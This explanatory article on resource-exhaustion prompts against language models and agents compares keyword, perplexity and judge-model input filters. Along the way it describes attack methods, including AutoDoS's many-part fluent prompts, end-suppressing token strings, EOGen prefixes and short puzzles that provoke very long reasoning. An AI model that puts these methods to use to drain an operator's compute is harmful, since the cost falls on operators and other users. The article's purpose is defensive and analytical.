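# Detecting resource-exhaustion prompts by meaning: judge models as input filters, and their limits

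## What an exhaustion prompt is and what it costs

An exhaustion prompt is an input that makes a language model, or an agent built on one, use far more computation, time or money than the request warrants. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools to search, run code or open files, then choosing its next step based on the result. The prompt need not contain anything forbidden or unusual. It may ask for a document, a repaired program or the answer to a riddle, and the only harm is the amount of work it causes. Security researchers use terms that imply an attacker, such as sponge attacks, resource consumption attacks and prompt-induced denial of service, but the definition here also covers prompts that well-meaning users write by accident.

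Operators try to catch such prompts with an input filter, which is any check that runs on a request before it reaches the target model, the model or agent being protected. Simple filters look for listed words or statistically improbable text. A newer kind uses a judge model, a second language model that reads the whole request and returns a verdict, here on whether the request is likely to exhaust resources. The judge has to predict how many resources the request will use before the target model starts processing it.

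### From request to cost

Language models process text as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. The target model first takes in the input tokens. Many current models then generate reasoning tokens, a stretch of working-out that comes before the answer, and after those the answer itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, a study of short puzzles that provoke very long reasoning, give the cost to a first approximation as:

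cost per request ≈ k × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here k is the provider's effective cost per token, which covers computing time, memory and energy. The user's request determines the number of input tokens. The other two numbers are determined only as the model runs, and on hard problems the reasoning tokens can far outnumber the rest.

The formula understates the computation needed for long outputs. To generate a token, a model of the usual design compares it with every token before it, so each new token takes slightly more computation than the last. Liu and colleagues give a fuller formula, in which the work of generating G tokens after an input of L tokens grows as G·L·d + G²·d + G·d², where d is the width of the model's internal vectors. For short outputs, the last term dominates and computation grows almost linearly with output length. Leaving constants aside,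 the squared term in G overtakes it once G exceeds d, which is in the thousands for large models, and exhaustion prompts are designed to produce outputs that long.

### What a loop does to the bill

Four requests show the range of what a judge has to sort.

- Request A: "Find the supplier's 2019 safety certificate. If a search fails, try other words. Continue until you have it."
- Request B: the same request, but ending "stop after five searches and tell me what you tried."
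- Request C: "Run the tests, fix what fails, and repeat until all pass."
- Request D: a short logic puzzle with exactly one answer, which a model needs a very large number of steps to reach.

A stopping criterion is the part of a request, or of the agent's settings, that determines when work ends, whether in success or failure. Request B has a stopping criterion for both outcomes, but Request A has one only for success. If the certificate is not online, an agent given Request A will keep searching until something outside the request stops it, such as a budget cap (a hard limit enforced by software).

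Some made-up but ordinary numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and request. At each step it generates 300 tokens and gets back 700 tokens of search results. All 1,000 stay in its context, and the model processes them again at every later call. After n calls the total is:

2,300 × n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens

If the first search succeeds, requests A and B each take two calls, one to search and one to reply, and use 5,600 tokens. When every search fails, request B takes six calls and uses 28,800 tokens. An agent still working on request A at its fiftieth call has used 1,340,000 tokens. It has made about eight times as many calls as request B but used about 47 times as many tokens, because the number of tokens re-read grows with the square of the number of calls.

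Providers can narrow this gap by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Rates differ, but if re-read tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, the gap shrinks from 47 times to about 18, still more than double the ratio of the calls. Fifty calls seems a reasonable guess. Eilon Cohen, in remarks published by the security vendor ReversingLabs, describes one user request turning into "dozens or hundreds of operations", though he gives no measurements.

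Request C has the same structure as request A. It ends when the tests pass, but it has no stopping condition if one of them cannot pass. Developers routinely give agents instructions like this. Request D involves no loop of tool calls, and its entire cost can come from the reasoning tokens in a single reply.

### Three kinds of exhaustion prompt

There are three kinds of exhaustion prompt. The first is a string of tokens that keeps the model from ending its answer. A model stops writing when it generates a special end marker, and researchers have found strings, mostly gibberish to a human reader, that make this marker improbable. The second is a fluent request for endless or enormous work, written in ordinary sentences and with a purpose that looks ordinary. Request A is of this kind if the certificate does not exist. The third, like request D, is a short problem whose solution is very long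 but does end in a definite answer.

Liu and colleagues ran examples of all three on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and counted the tokens each model generated. Engorgio produces end-suppressing strings, and AutoDoS produces long, fluent prompts. For comparison, they used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

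| Prompts | Kind | Average tokens generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | legitimate, easy | 1,158 |
| AIME 2024 | legitimate, hard | 11,926 |
| Engorgio | end-suppressing strings | 282 to 731, depending on the version |
| AutoDoS | fluent request for enormous work | 11,585 |
| Liu and colleagues' puzzles | short, finite problem | 18,759 |

Engorgio's end-suppressing strings failed, drawing shorter outputs than a factual question did. This was a fair test of the risk to a deployed service but not of the method in general, because Engorgio needs access to a model's internals and these models received its strings as plain queries. Operators of open models have more reason to worry about these strings, since anyone can study those models' internals.

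AutoDoS prompts make models write very long answers, while the puzzles make them reason at length. AutoDoS prompts averaged 5,215 input tokens and led to only 1,187 reasoning tokens on the reasoning models, so nearly all the generated tokens were in the answer. The puzzles averaged 181 input tokens. A still shorter version, at 60 input tokens, led to 17,096 generated tokens, or about 287 per input token.

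The AIME row shows a difficulty for anyone building a judge: honest contest problems use ten times the resources of factual questions and slightly more than AutoDoS prompts. High resource use alone therefore cannot make something an exhaustion prompt, and the definition depends heavily on the words "than the request warrants". The service is meant for a pupil who wants an olympiad problem solved, not for someone who sends a thousand purposeless puzzles, but a single puzzle may look the same in both cases.

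Output length also depends on the target model as much as on the prompt's text. The 181-token puzzles averaged 2,688 generated tokens on Kimi-K2 and 30,924 on MiniMax-M2, more than eleven times as many for identical prompts. A judge without information about the target model can at best rank requests by risk. Newer models have since replaced several of the ten, so the proportions in the table are more useful than the absolute counts.

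Other researchers classify attacks differently. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how they read: non-semantic, fully semantic, or a mixture in which a meaningless fragment sits inside meaningful text. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts them by how the model responds. In overthinking, the output stays on task and would end normally but runs longer than is useful. In unbounded drift, generation no longer follows the task or no longer heads for an end. Request D produces overthinking, and a successful end-suppressing string produces drift. Request A fits neither label well, because every search is on task but nothing leads towards an end if the certificate does not exist.

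The survey also notes that agents working directly on a computer may start background processes with no clear stopping condition. Such a process can keep consuming resources after the model has generated its last token, and counting tokens won't detect this.

### Who pays

Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost, because the user pays a fixed monthly fee for a quota of messages and a message that triggers 18,000 tokens counts the same as one that triggers 200. Under metered use, the application's owner pays. For example, a company that puts a support agent on its website pays the model provider for every token, while the visitor who typed the request usually pays nothing.

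Exhaustion prompts make other users wait longer. Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight graphics processors that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. When one request in ten was malicious and responses were limited to 32,000 tokens each, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of legitimate replies the server produced fell from 8.52 to 4.28 a minute.

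The formula gives nearly the same result as the simulation. If a share p of requests each use r times as many tokens as the others, they take up p·r / (p·r + 1 − p) of the total. The puzzles use about 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA questions, so if one request in ten is a puzzle, puzzles take up 64% of the total. The match is this close partly by luck, because the token averages cover ten models and the simulation covers only one server. The result also depends heavily on the choice of SimpleQA as the legitimate traffic. If the honest users had been sending AIME problems, the same puzzles would have taken up about 15%.

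A service can become overloaded without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point to the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic, combined with an underestimate of the computing resources its reasoning would need, saturated capacity and disrupted the service.

OWASP, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks are a common reference in the security industry, calls this risk Unbounded Consumption. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the last of ten entries in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, defines it as a weakness in the application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". The entry also covers the theft of a model through mass querying. Two of its examples, resource-intensive queries and "denial of wallet", concern exhaustion prompts directly. In denial of wallet, an attacker runs up a pay-per-use bill instead of taking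 the service down.

OWASP lists fifteen countermeasures there, and several, such as watermarking and access controls on model repositories, are irrelevant to exhaustion prompts. Most of the relevant ones, such as rate limits, quotas, timeouts and monitoring, act on volume and duration. OWASP also lists input validation, but only as a limit on size, which a 60-token puzzle easily passes. The closest it comes to suggesting a judge model is a line about training models to detect adversarial queries.

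OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026. Unbounded Consumption now ranks sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti, gives the same rank and reports that the emphasis has shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation for almost nothing. It cites reasoning models and chains of connected tools among the reasons.

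The climb from tenth to sixth is weaker evidence of growing harm than it looks, because the ranking mostly reflects what people who defend these systems worry about. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents counts for the rest.

### Measuring a judge

A judge can err by letting an exhaustion prompt through or by stopping a legitimate request. Recall is the share of exhaustion prompts that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are exhaustion prompts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

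Precision and F1 depend heavily on the mix of traffic, while recall and the false positive rate do not, because each of those is measured on only one group of requests. On a test set of 5,000 exhaustion prompts and 5,000 legitimate requests, a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 4,500 exhaustion prompts and 100 legitimate requests. Its precision is 98% and its F1 is 0.94.

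If the same judge screens 10,000 live requests, of which 100 are exhaustion prompts, it catches 90 of them and also flags 198 legitimate requests. F1 drops to 0.46 and precision to 31%, so more than two-thirds of the requests the filter blocks are legitimate.

Sivaroopan and colleagues compare their detector with others by F1, which is reasonable when every detector is tested on the same prompts. An operator also needs the false positive rate and an estimate of how rare exhaustion prompts are in live traffic. The choice of legitimate requests for the test matters just as much, because a judge that never flags a factual question may still flag request C every time.

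## Why keyword and perplexity filters miss ordinary-looking requests

A keyword filter is an input filter that compares each request with a list of words or patterns, typically after converting the request to lower case. It blocks the request if any entry matches and otherwise passes it to the target model, regardless of what the surrounding text means.

Suppose an operator starts with a keyword list containing "forever", "infinite", "never stop" and "repeat 10,000 times". These are sensible first choices, because a request containing one of them may well be asking for endless work. The table shows the results of applying the list to requests A, B and C and to a programmer's question.

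| Request | Entries matched | Verdict | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: search until the certificate turns up | none | passes | no upper limit if the certificate is not online |
| B: the same search, at most five attempts | none | passes | six calls at most |
| C: fix the code and repeat until all tests pass | none | passes | modest, unless a test cannot pass |
| "Why does this infinite loop never stop?" | "infinite", "never stop" | blocked | one short answer |

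Request C contains "repeat", but the entry on the list also requires the number. So the filter lets request A through and blocks a question that a model can answer in a paragraph. On a service for programmers, many matches would probably be like this one, since programmers often ask about loops that don't end.

### Why a longer list does not help

Adding "until" to the keyword list blocks request A and still passes request B, but it also blocks request C and "summarise the minutes from March until June". A user who instead ends request A with "I can't close the file without it" gives the agent much the same instruction without using a listed word.

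The deeper problem is that request A's cost comes from how its instructions combine. The agent tries again after a failure, nothing tells it when to give up, and the certificate may be impossible to find. With the same made-up figures as before, removing any one of these conditions makes the request cheap:

| Tries again after failure | Told when to give up | Certificate is online | Total tokens |
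| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 5,600 |
| yes | yes, after five searches | no | 28,800 |
| yes | no | yes, first search finds it | 5,600 |
| yes | no | no | 1,340,000 by the fiftieth call, and rising |

Each instruction is common in legitimate requests. "If a search fails, try other words" is good advice for any researcher. Request A uses so many resources partly because it never says when to stop, and this omission is even harder for a word list to catch, because a list can only match words that are present. The request also doesn't say whether the certificate is online. A judge model can't tell that from the text either, but it can recognise that the search might fail.

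A keyword filter blocks a request that contains any one of its listed phrases, but how much compute request A uses depends on whether it both asks for retries and sets no limit. An operator can write a rule that blocks any request with a retry phrase and no limit phrase, which would sort requests A and B correctly. But people state limits in many ways ("give it five goes", "drop it if it's not in the archive"), and a word like "stop" may have nothing to do with the loop, as in "list every stop on route 5". A rule that covered these cases would have to parse English, which a language model already does better than a handwritten rule would.

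Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, describes similar problems in detecting unsafe topics and personal data. On unsafe topics, Radwan and Deschamps's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* calls keyword blocklists "insufficient" because users can easily get round them and because they ignore context, which leads to poor recall. On personal data, Cloudflare's *Take control of public AI application security* says that regular expressions, which are formal patterns for matching text, are fast and easy to customise, but that they need frequent updates and miss information that a sentence reveals indirectly. For example, a pattern for card numbers would miss a message in which a customer mentions their bank and the last four digits of their card.

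This is weak evidence about exhaustion prompts, because neither post is about them, Radwan and Deschamps give no measured rates for keyword lists, and Cloudflare sells the model-based alternative. But the weaknesses they describe come from matching text against patterns, so they probably apply to exhaustion prompts too.

### The same words at different sizes

Some requests can consume a lot of computing resources without any retry loop. The request "compare every supplier in the attached list with every other" requires 190 comparisons for 20 suppliers and 1,999,000 for 2,000 suppliers. The request "list every order in which the van could visit these addresses" has 120 possible orders for five addresses and more than 1.3 trillion for 15.

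The same instruction can require a little computation or a lot, depending on how large the input is and how fast the work grows with its size. Suppliers and delivery vans, for example, are harmless topics at any input size, so a filter that sorts requests by topic can't separate the two cases. A filter that receives the instruction without the attachment can't separate them by any method, so an operator should at least pass it the number of items.

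An agent with tools may write a short program to do the comparisons, which uses fewer tokens but more processor time. This is one reason for an operator to consider how much work a request requires as well as how long the reply is.

Schwarz (2025) argues more broadly in *Unvalidated Trust* that many safeguards rely on detecting explicitly harmful strings, which covers only part of the risk. Working alone, he sent text-only prompts to a few models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, between August 20 and September 10, 2025, and sorted his findings into 41 patterns. He never ran any of the output, so his tests can show how models respond to inputs without forbidden words, but not how much computation a task would use when carried out. The argument about growth needs only arithmetic and doesn't depend on his experiments.

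### What perplexity measures

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds statistically improbable. A scoring model, often a small one, reads the request and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N for a request of N tokens, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) )

A request's perplexity equals the N-th root of 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N). The filter blocks any request whose perplexity exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

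Suppose the scoring model gives the four tokens of a fluent phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004 and the perplexity is about 4, which is equivalent, on average, to an even choice among four tokens. Four tokens of a jumbled string might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.00005, with a product of 10⁻¹⁵ and a perplexity of about 5,600. Any threshold from ten to several thousand separates the two.

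End-suppressing strings tend to look like the second example because the search that produces them picks tokens for their effect on the end marker and usually doesn't reward readable text. In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured perplexities of roughly 150,000 to 320,000 for strings from GCG, a search method that uses a model's internal gradients to choose tokens. A model that guessed evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000, so a scoring model with a vocabulary of that size would predict these strings less well than even guessing would.

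A perplexity filter can still catch attack prompts that use only real words. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes EOGen, which searches for very short prefixes made only of English words. On Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the prefixes led to outputs averaging 1.39 times the model's context window, the amount of text it can normally handle at once. Each word would pass a dictionary check, but the sequence is improbable, so its perplexity is high. In tests by Sivaroopan and colleagues, a perplexity filter reached an F1 between 95.77 and 99.19 out of 100 on EOGen and two other attacks that use meaningless strings, but only 36.51 on AutoDoS.

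The score is low because the formula uses only the probability of each token and the number of tokens in the request, not the work that the request causes. Requests A and B share most of their words, so they would have similar perplexities however much they differ in the computation they require, and no threshold separates them. Lowering the threshold mostly blocks other legitimate text that is hard to predict, such as part numbers, error logs, rare surnames and languages that were rare in the scoring model's training data.

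Perplexity's second weakness is that it is an average, so a long fluent passage can hide a short jumbled one. If the four jumbled tokens above sit among 96 tokens with a perplexity of about 4, the perplexity of the whole is only about 5.3. Operators can expose the jumbled part by scoring short stretches of the request separately. Nothing similar works for a fully fluent request, because it has no improbable stretch to find.

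### AutoDoS: a fluent request with very many parts

AutoDoS, the method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues introduce in *Crabs*, starts from an ordinary question. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the experiments, splits the question into many separate sub-questions, and the finished prompt asks for a detailed answer to each. Because a language model writes the text, and language models mostly choose likely tokens, the prompt gets low perplexity with almost no extra effort.

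These prompts exhaust resources by multiplying questions, without a loop or an unreachable goal. Ten topics with ten sub-questions each require 100 answers, and at 80 tokens an answer the reply runs to 8,000 tokens. Each sub-question would take little compute if a user asked it alone. The prompts also mention a modest length for the reply, but their other instructions override it, so a keyword rule that exempts requests stating a limit would exempt these too.

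Zhang and colleagues compared AutoDoS with five older kinds of prompt, labelled Repeat, Recursion, Count, LongText and Code. Judging by the labels, several of these are plain requests for endless output, the kind a keyword list is meant to catch. On GPT-4o-mini, the older prompts produced between 112 and 3,395 tokens on average, while AutoDoS reached the model's output limit of 16,384. On two smaller models, AutoDoS reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, while the most effective older prompt averaged 6,578. On these models, a list aimed at the plain wording would therefore catch prompts that produce shorter outputs but miss AutoDoS, which produced the longest.

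They also tried a filter that looks for prompts resembling one another, assuming that an attacker will send many near-copies. Typical requests scored 0.41 on their scale, where higher scores mean less similarity, and AutoDoS prompts scored between 0.67 and 0.72. The AutoDoS prompts were more varied than normal traffic, so this filter missed them too. It would have caught four of the five older kinds of attack, which scored between 0.14 and 0.22.

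Server latency rose about 250-fold on Ministral, the figure given in the abstract, but about 100-fold on Qwen and Llama and about 20-fold on Gemma. Part of the difference is because Gemma was already much slower on normal requests.

### Whether the target model declines such requests itself

A request that gets past both filters still reaches the target model, which reads the whole text and might decline it. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested how often this happens when the model has a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code the model writes, in this test on the provider's machines. His benchmark, CIRCLE, has 1,260 prompts designed to exhaust processor time, memory or disk space. The prompts go to the models without passing through an input filter, so CIRCLE measures how the target models behave and can't be used to calculate any filter's recall.

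Sixty of the prompts are "direct", which Chua describes as explicitly malicious. The other 1,200 are "indirect" and combine each of 60 tasks with 20 introductions that give a plausible reason for the work, such as tuning a test system. Chua ran the prompts on seven OpenAI and Google models from the first half of 2025, which have since been superseded. A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorted each result into one of six outcomes: the tested model refused, offered a safer alternative, asked a question, wrote code that was wrong or too simple, completed the task, or ran out of time.

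Overall refusal rates were low, ranging from 0.5% of prompts for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, which also completed the most tasks (70.2%). The table gives the rates by version for three of the seven models. The remaining prompts in each row ended in one of the other three outcomes.

| Model | Version | Refused | Completed | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | direct | 0.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% |
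| GPT-4.1 | indirect | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | direct | 0.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | indirect | 1.7% | 16.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | direct | 13.3% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | indirect | 4.3% | 20.8% | 64.2% |

Of the seven models Chua tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused direct prompts more often than indirect ones, and it refused just eight of 60 direct prompts (13.3%). The other six refused almost no direct prompts, so disguising a request could hardly lower their refusal rates. These results don't support Chua's conclusion that indirect prompts "substantially weaken model defenses". *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, repeats that conclusion and applies it to all the models.

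The timeout results are also mixed. Indirect prompts timed out more often on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but less often on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google stops code after 30 seconds, so timeouts on its models partly reflect that strict limit.

The difference between the versions may be small because even a direct prompt can look ordinary. The direct prompt that Chua prints as an example contains no sign of bad intent and asks for a harmless encoding task, repeated for a set period of at most two and a half minutes. Chua also kept the prompts within the usual limits of code interpreters, such as one or two gigabytes of memory. Completing the task would be the right response for a user who really is tuning a test system, so the completion rates are not failure rates.

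The scoring is somewhat uncertain because, according to the review, Chua reports no measure of agreement between raters, and GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models tested. But outright refusals are easy to recognise, and errors in the other categories would not change the main result much. Six of the seven models completed or timed out on more than half of the prompts, so an operator can't rely on the target model to refuse heavy work.

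## What to ask the judge: does the request say when to stop?

An operator can ask the judge model whether a request contains a stopping criterion, and most of the evidence for the answer is in the request's text. This question is narrower than whether the request will use too many resources, which would require the judge to guess how the target model works, what is on the web and how much the operator considers too much. The question about stopping still needs to be broken down, because request A says when to stop if the task succeeds but not if it fails.

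### Four questions about each repetition

A repetition here means any instruction that may make the agent do the same kind of thing more than once. The judge can ask four questions about each one:

- **Success test:** can the agent check whether it has reached the goal?
- **Exit:** what should the agent do if the goal proves impossible?
- **Bound:** is there a limit on attempts, items, time or money?
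- **Progress:** does each repetition bring the work measurably closer to its end?

Request C has a nearly ideal success test, because the test software reports a pass or a failure each time. Request A has a reasonable one, since an agent can recognise the certificate by the supplier's name and the year. "Improve this essay until it is perfect" has a goal but no success test, and an agent can always find another sentence to change.

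Exits are harder to write than success tests. *General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a language model write the termination conditions for a robot's task. Its example is checking whether there is a window near a bed. The robot can stop as soon as it sees a window, but it must check both sides of the bed before answering "no". That search ends because there are only two sides to check. In request A, no number of failed searches shows that the certificate is not online, so adding "stop if it doesn't exist" would give the agent a condition it can't check. "Stop after five searches" works because the agent can count, so a bound often serves as an exit too.

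The judge should return the size of any bound along with its verdict, because a request that says when to stop can still use many tokens. With the same made-up token figures as before, "stop after 100 searches" allows an agent to use about 5.3 million tokens.

A bound also has to apply to the right repetition. The request "search each archive at most five times, and keep looking for new archives" limits the searches within each archive but not the number of archives. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about software in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, using a tool that scans agents' code for missing bounds. They argue that a limit must cover the path that repeats, not just appear somewhere in the code.

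*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five conditions that should each be able to end an agent's loop: a verified goal, a cap on steps, an exhausted budget, a lack of progress and an error that retrying can't fix. These closely match the four questions, with the cap and the budget both counting as bounds. The guide is for people who build the loop, and their software can check each condition while the agent runs. A judge at the input has to infer from the request's text whether any of the conditions would ever be met.

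### Measuring progress with a ranking function

Termination analysis, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs end, has an exact version of the progress question. A ranking function gives each state of the work a value that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. The simplest kind uses whole numbers that never go below zero:

f(next state) ≤ f(current state) − 1, with f ≥ 0

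For the request "rename these 12 files one at a time", f can be the number of files left to rename. It starts at 12, falls by one with each file, and can't go below zero. The work therefore ends, and the starting value of f is an upper limit on the number of steps.

Both conditions are necessary. "Read this page, then every page it links to, and so on" starts with one unread page. If every page has 20 new links, there are 20 unread pages after the first is read and 39 after the second, so the number doesn't fall at every step. "Keep polishing the summary until no improvement is possible" can break the other condition. If each edit is half the size of the one before, the edits shrink at every step but never reach zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats ever smaller and less consequential changes by a coding agent as a sign that the loop has stalled.

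Request B has an obvious ranking function, the number of searches left, which falls from five to zero. Request A has no useful one, because an agent can nearly always think of another way to word a search. For request C, the natural candidate is the number of failing tests. But repairing one part of a program can break another, so the count might go 7, 4, 5, 2, 3. Because the count can rise, it is not a ranking function, although a developer seeing those numbers would reasonably expect the work to finish.

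If the model works through the puzzle in Request D systematically, the number of possibilities it has not yet ruled out is a ranking function. This shows that the work will end, but the number starts out enormous, so the work may still take a lot of compute.

The judge doesn't need this notation. We can instruct it to name something that shrinks with every repetition, give its starting value if the request contains one, and otherwise answer "none".

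### A procedure that quotes its evidence

The four questions fit into a procedure that the judge can follow for any request:

1. List the goals.
2. Find each repetition. Some are explicit ("repeat", "continue until"), while others follow from phrases like "every supplier" or "if a search fails".
3. For each repetition, quote the words that bound it, or write "none".
4. Note any bound in the agent's own settings and which repetitions it covers.
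5. Return a short verdict in fixed fields, including the quoted words.

For request A, on an agent whose settings allow 50 calls to the model, the verdict might be:

```
goal:                 find the supplier's 2019 safety certificate
repetition:           "If a search fails, try other words."
success test:         "Continue until you have it."
exit if impossible:   none
bound in request:     none
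bound in settings:    50 calls, covers the repetition
shrinking quantity:   none
verdict:              lacks an exit
```

If the judge has to quote the words that set a limit, the operator can use ordinary software to check that those words appear in the request, and reject any verdict that relies on a limit the judge made up. The software can't check whether the words limit the right repetition, or whether another instruction overrides them, as one does in the AutoDoS prompts.

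Most agent software already has settings that limit how many steps an agent can take. Hou and colleagues list examples from four toolkits for building agents: `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI and a recursion limit in LangGraph. A judge that receives only the user's text has no access to these values, so the operator has to include them in the judge's instructions.

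The operator also has to know what each setting counts. Hou and colleagues describe a case in bisheng, an open-source project, where the code that calls the model contains its own loop. The loop continues for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, with no limit on their number. A setting that counted calls to this code could count the whole loop as one call.

The verdict should distinguish limits in the settings from limits in the request, because a general cap can let work continue long after it has stopped being worthwhile. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical cap. With the made-up figures, even a cap of 20 calls would let request A use 236,000 tokens, about eight times as many as request B uses when every search fails.

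### Verdicts on requests A to D

| Request | Success test | Exit or bound in the request | Shrinking quantity | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: search until the certificate turns up | the certificate | none | none | lacks an exit |
| B: the same search, at most five attempts | the certificate | "stop after five searches" | searches left, from five | passes |
| C: fix the code and repeat until all tests pass | the test results | none | none guaranteed | lacks an exit, but is normal work |
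| D: a logic puzzle with a very long solution | the one valid answer | none, and no instruction to repeat | possibilities left, from a huge number | passes, although it is expensive |

Requests A and C get the same answers to all four questions, so the judge can separate them only by looking beyond the stopping criterion. Each test run in request C shows what is still wrong, and developers usually write tests that their code can pass. A failed search in request A reveals little about whether the next one will succeed. These judgements about plausibility can be wrong. If one of the tests can't pass, request C can run as long as request A. The verdict should therefore have separate fields for whether the text lacks an exit and whether the request looks like normal work.

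Request D passes because its work ends, and the four questions cover only that. An operator who also wants to catch finite problems that take a lot of computation needs other evidence.

### Why a missing exit reveals little about intent

People leave limits out of requests because they assume common sense. A manager who asks a human assistant to find a certificate doesn't add "and give up if it takes all week", because any sensible assistant would know roughly how much the certificate is worth and report after an hour or two that it isn't turning up. The manager makes the same assumption when typing the request into an AI agent, but the agent may keep searching. Someone who wanted to waste the operator's money could send exactly the same request.

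There seem to be no published figures on how often ordinary users leave out a stopping condition, but made-up numbers show the difficulty. Suppose 1% of the requests to an agent are exhaustion prompts and 95% of those lack a stopping condition, while 20% of legitimate requests also lack one. Out of 10,000 requests, a judge that makes no mistakes will flag 95 exhaustion prompts and 1,980 legitimate requests. If the operator blocks everything the judge flags, about 95% of the blocked requests will be legitimate.

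The lack of a stopping condition is better evidence that a request needs a limit than that the user means harm. A stated limit doesn't prove good intent either, since an attacker can ask for 100 searches as easily as for endless ones.

### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The question of whether a program will stop is called the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own text and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops for ever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

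The result applies to judges because a user can ask an agent to run any program to the end. No judge can be right about every such request, however capable its model. But the proof doesn't limit how often a judge can be right about the requests people actually send.

It also doesn't make stated bounds hard to check. For example, one calculation starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that it ends for every starting number, and nobody has succeeded. But if the instructions add "or until you have done 1,000 steps", anyone can see that it ends. The judge's task in the procedure above is mostly this easier kind, because the judge looks for a bound and doesn't have to prove that unbounded work would finish.

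The small programming language LOOP is built on the same idea. A loop's number of repetitions must be set before it starts, so every program ends. LOOP can't express some computations, and nested loops can still take an extremely long time. Requests with limits can also run too long, since a limit guarantees an end but may be far too high.

"No bound found" should mean only that the judge can't show that the work ends, not that the work will run forever, because most searches without a limit succeed quickly.

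For everyday requests, a judge is limited more by missing facts about the world, such as whether the certificate is online, and no advance in logic would supply them. An operator's question also differs from Turing's, because the operator needs to know whether a request will use more than, say, 100,000 tokens. Running the request and counting the tokens always gives the correct answer, but an input filter exists to avoid that computation.

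### How well models predict whether programs end

The best measurements of how well language models judge termination come from computer code. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 2,328 C programs in the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, a yearly competition for program-verification software. About two thirds of the programs end on every input, and the rest can run forever on at least one. The models had to say whether each program always ends, or answer "unknown".

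If a program could run forever, the model also had to prove this by supplying a witness, which is a graph of the program's states containing a cycle that the program can enter and never leave. A separate verification tool then checked the witness.

| Model | F1, programs that always end | F1, programs that can run for ever | Correct "can run for ever" verdicts with a valid proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
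| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

The two strongest models, both since superseded, score high. A program that always answered "ends" would get an F1 of 0.79 in the first column and zero in the second. GPT-4o, the only one of the five that doesn't generate reasoning tokens, falls below 0.79 partly because it answered "unknown" 26% of the time, which counts as an error.

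The right-hand column shows that when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run for ever, its proof failed the check more often than not. Most of the rejected proofs were well-formed graphs that were wrong about the program. An operator should therefore expect a judge to give bad reasons for some correct verdicts, which is a good argument for requesting fields that software can check, such as quoted words.

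The gap is much smaller on easy cases. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph on the first attempt 80% of the time. When Sultan and colleagues asked the model instead for the exact input condition that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero", it was right 87% of the time. On 40 programs with more complicated conditions, involving squares and products, the figure fell to 77%.

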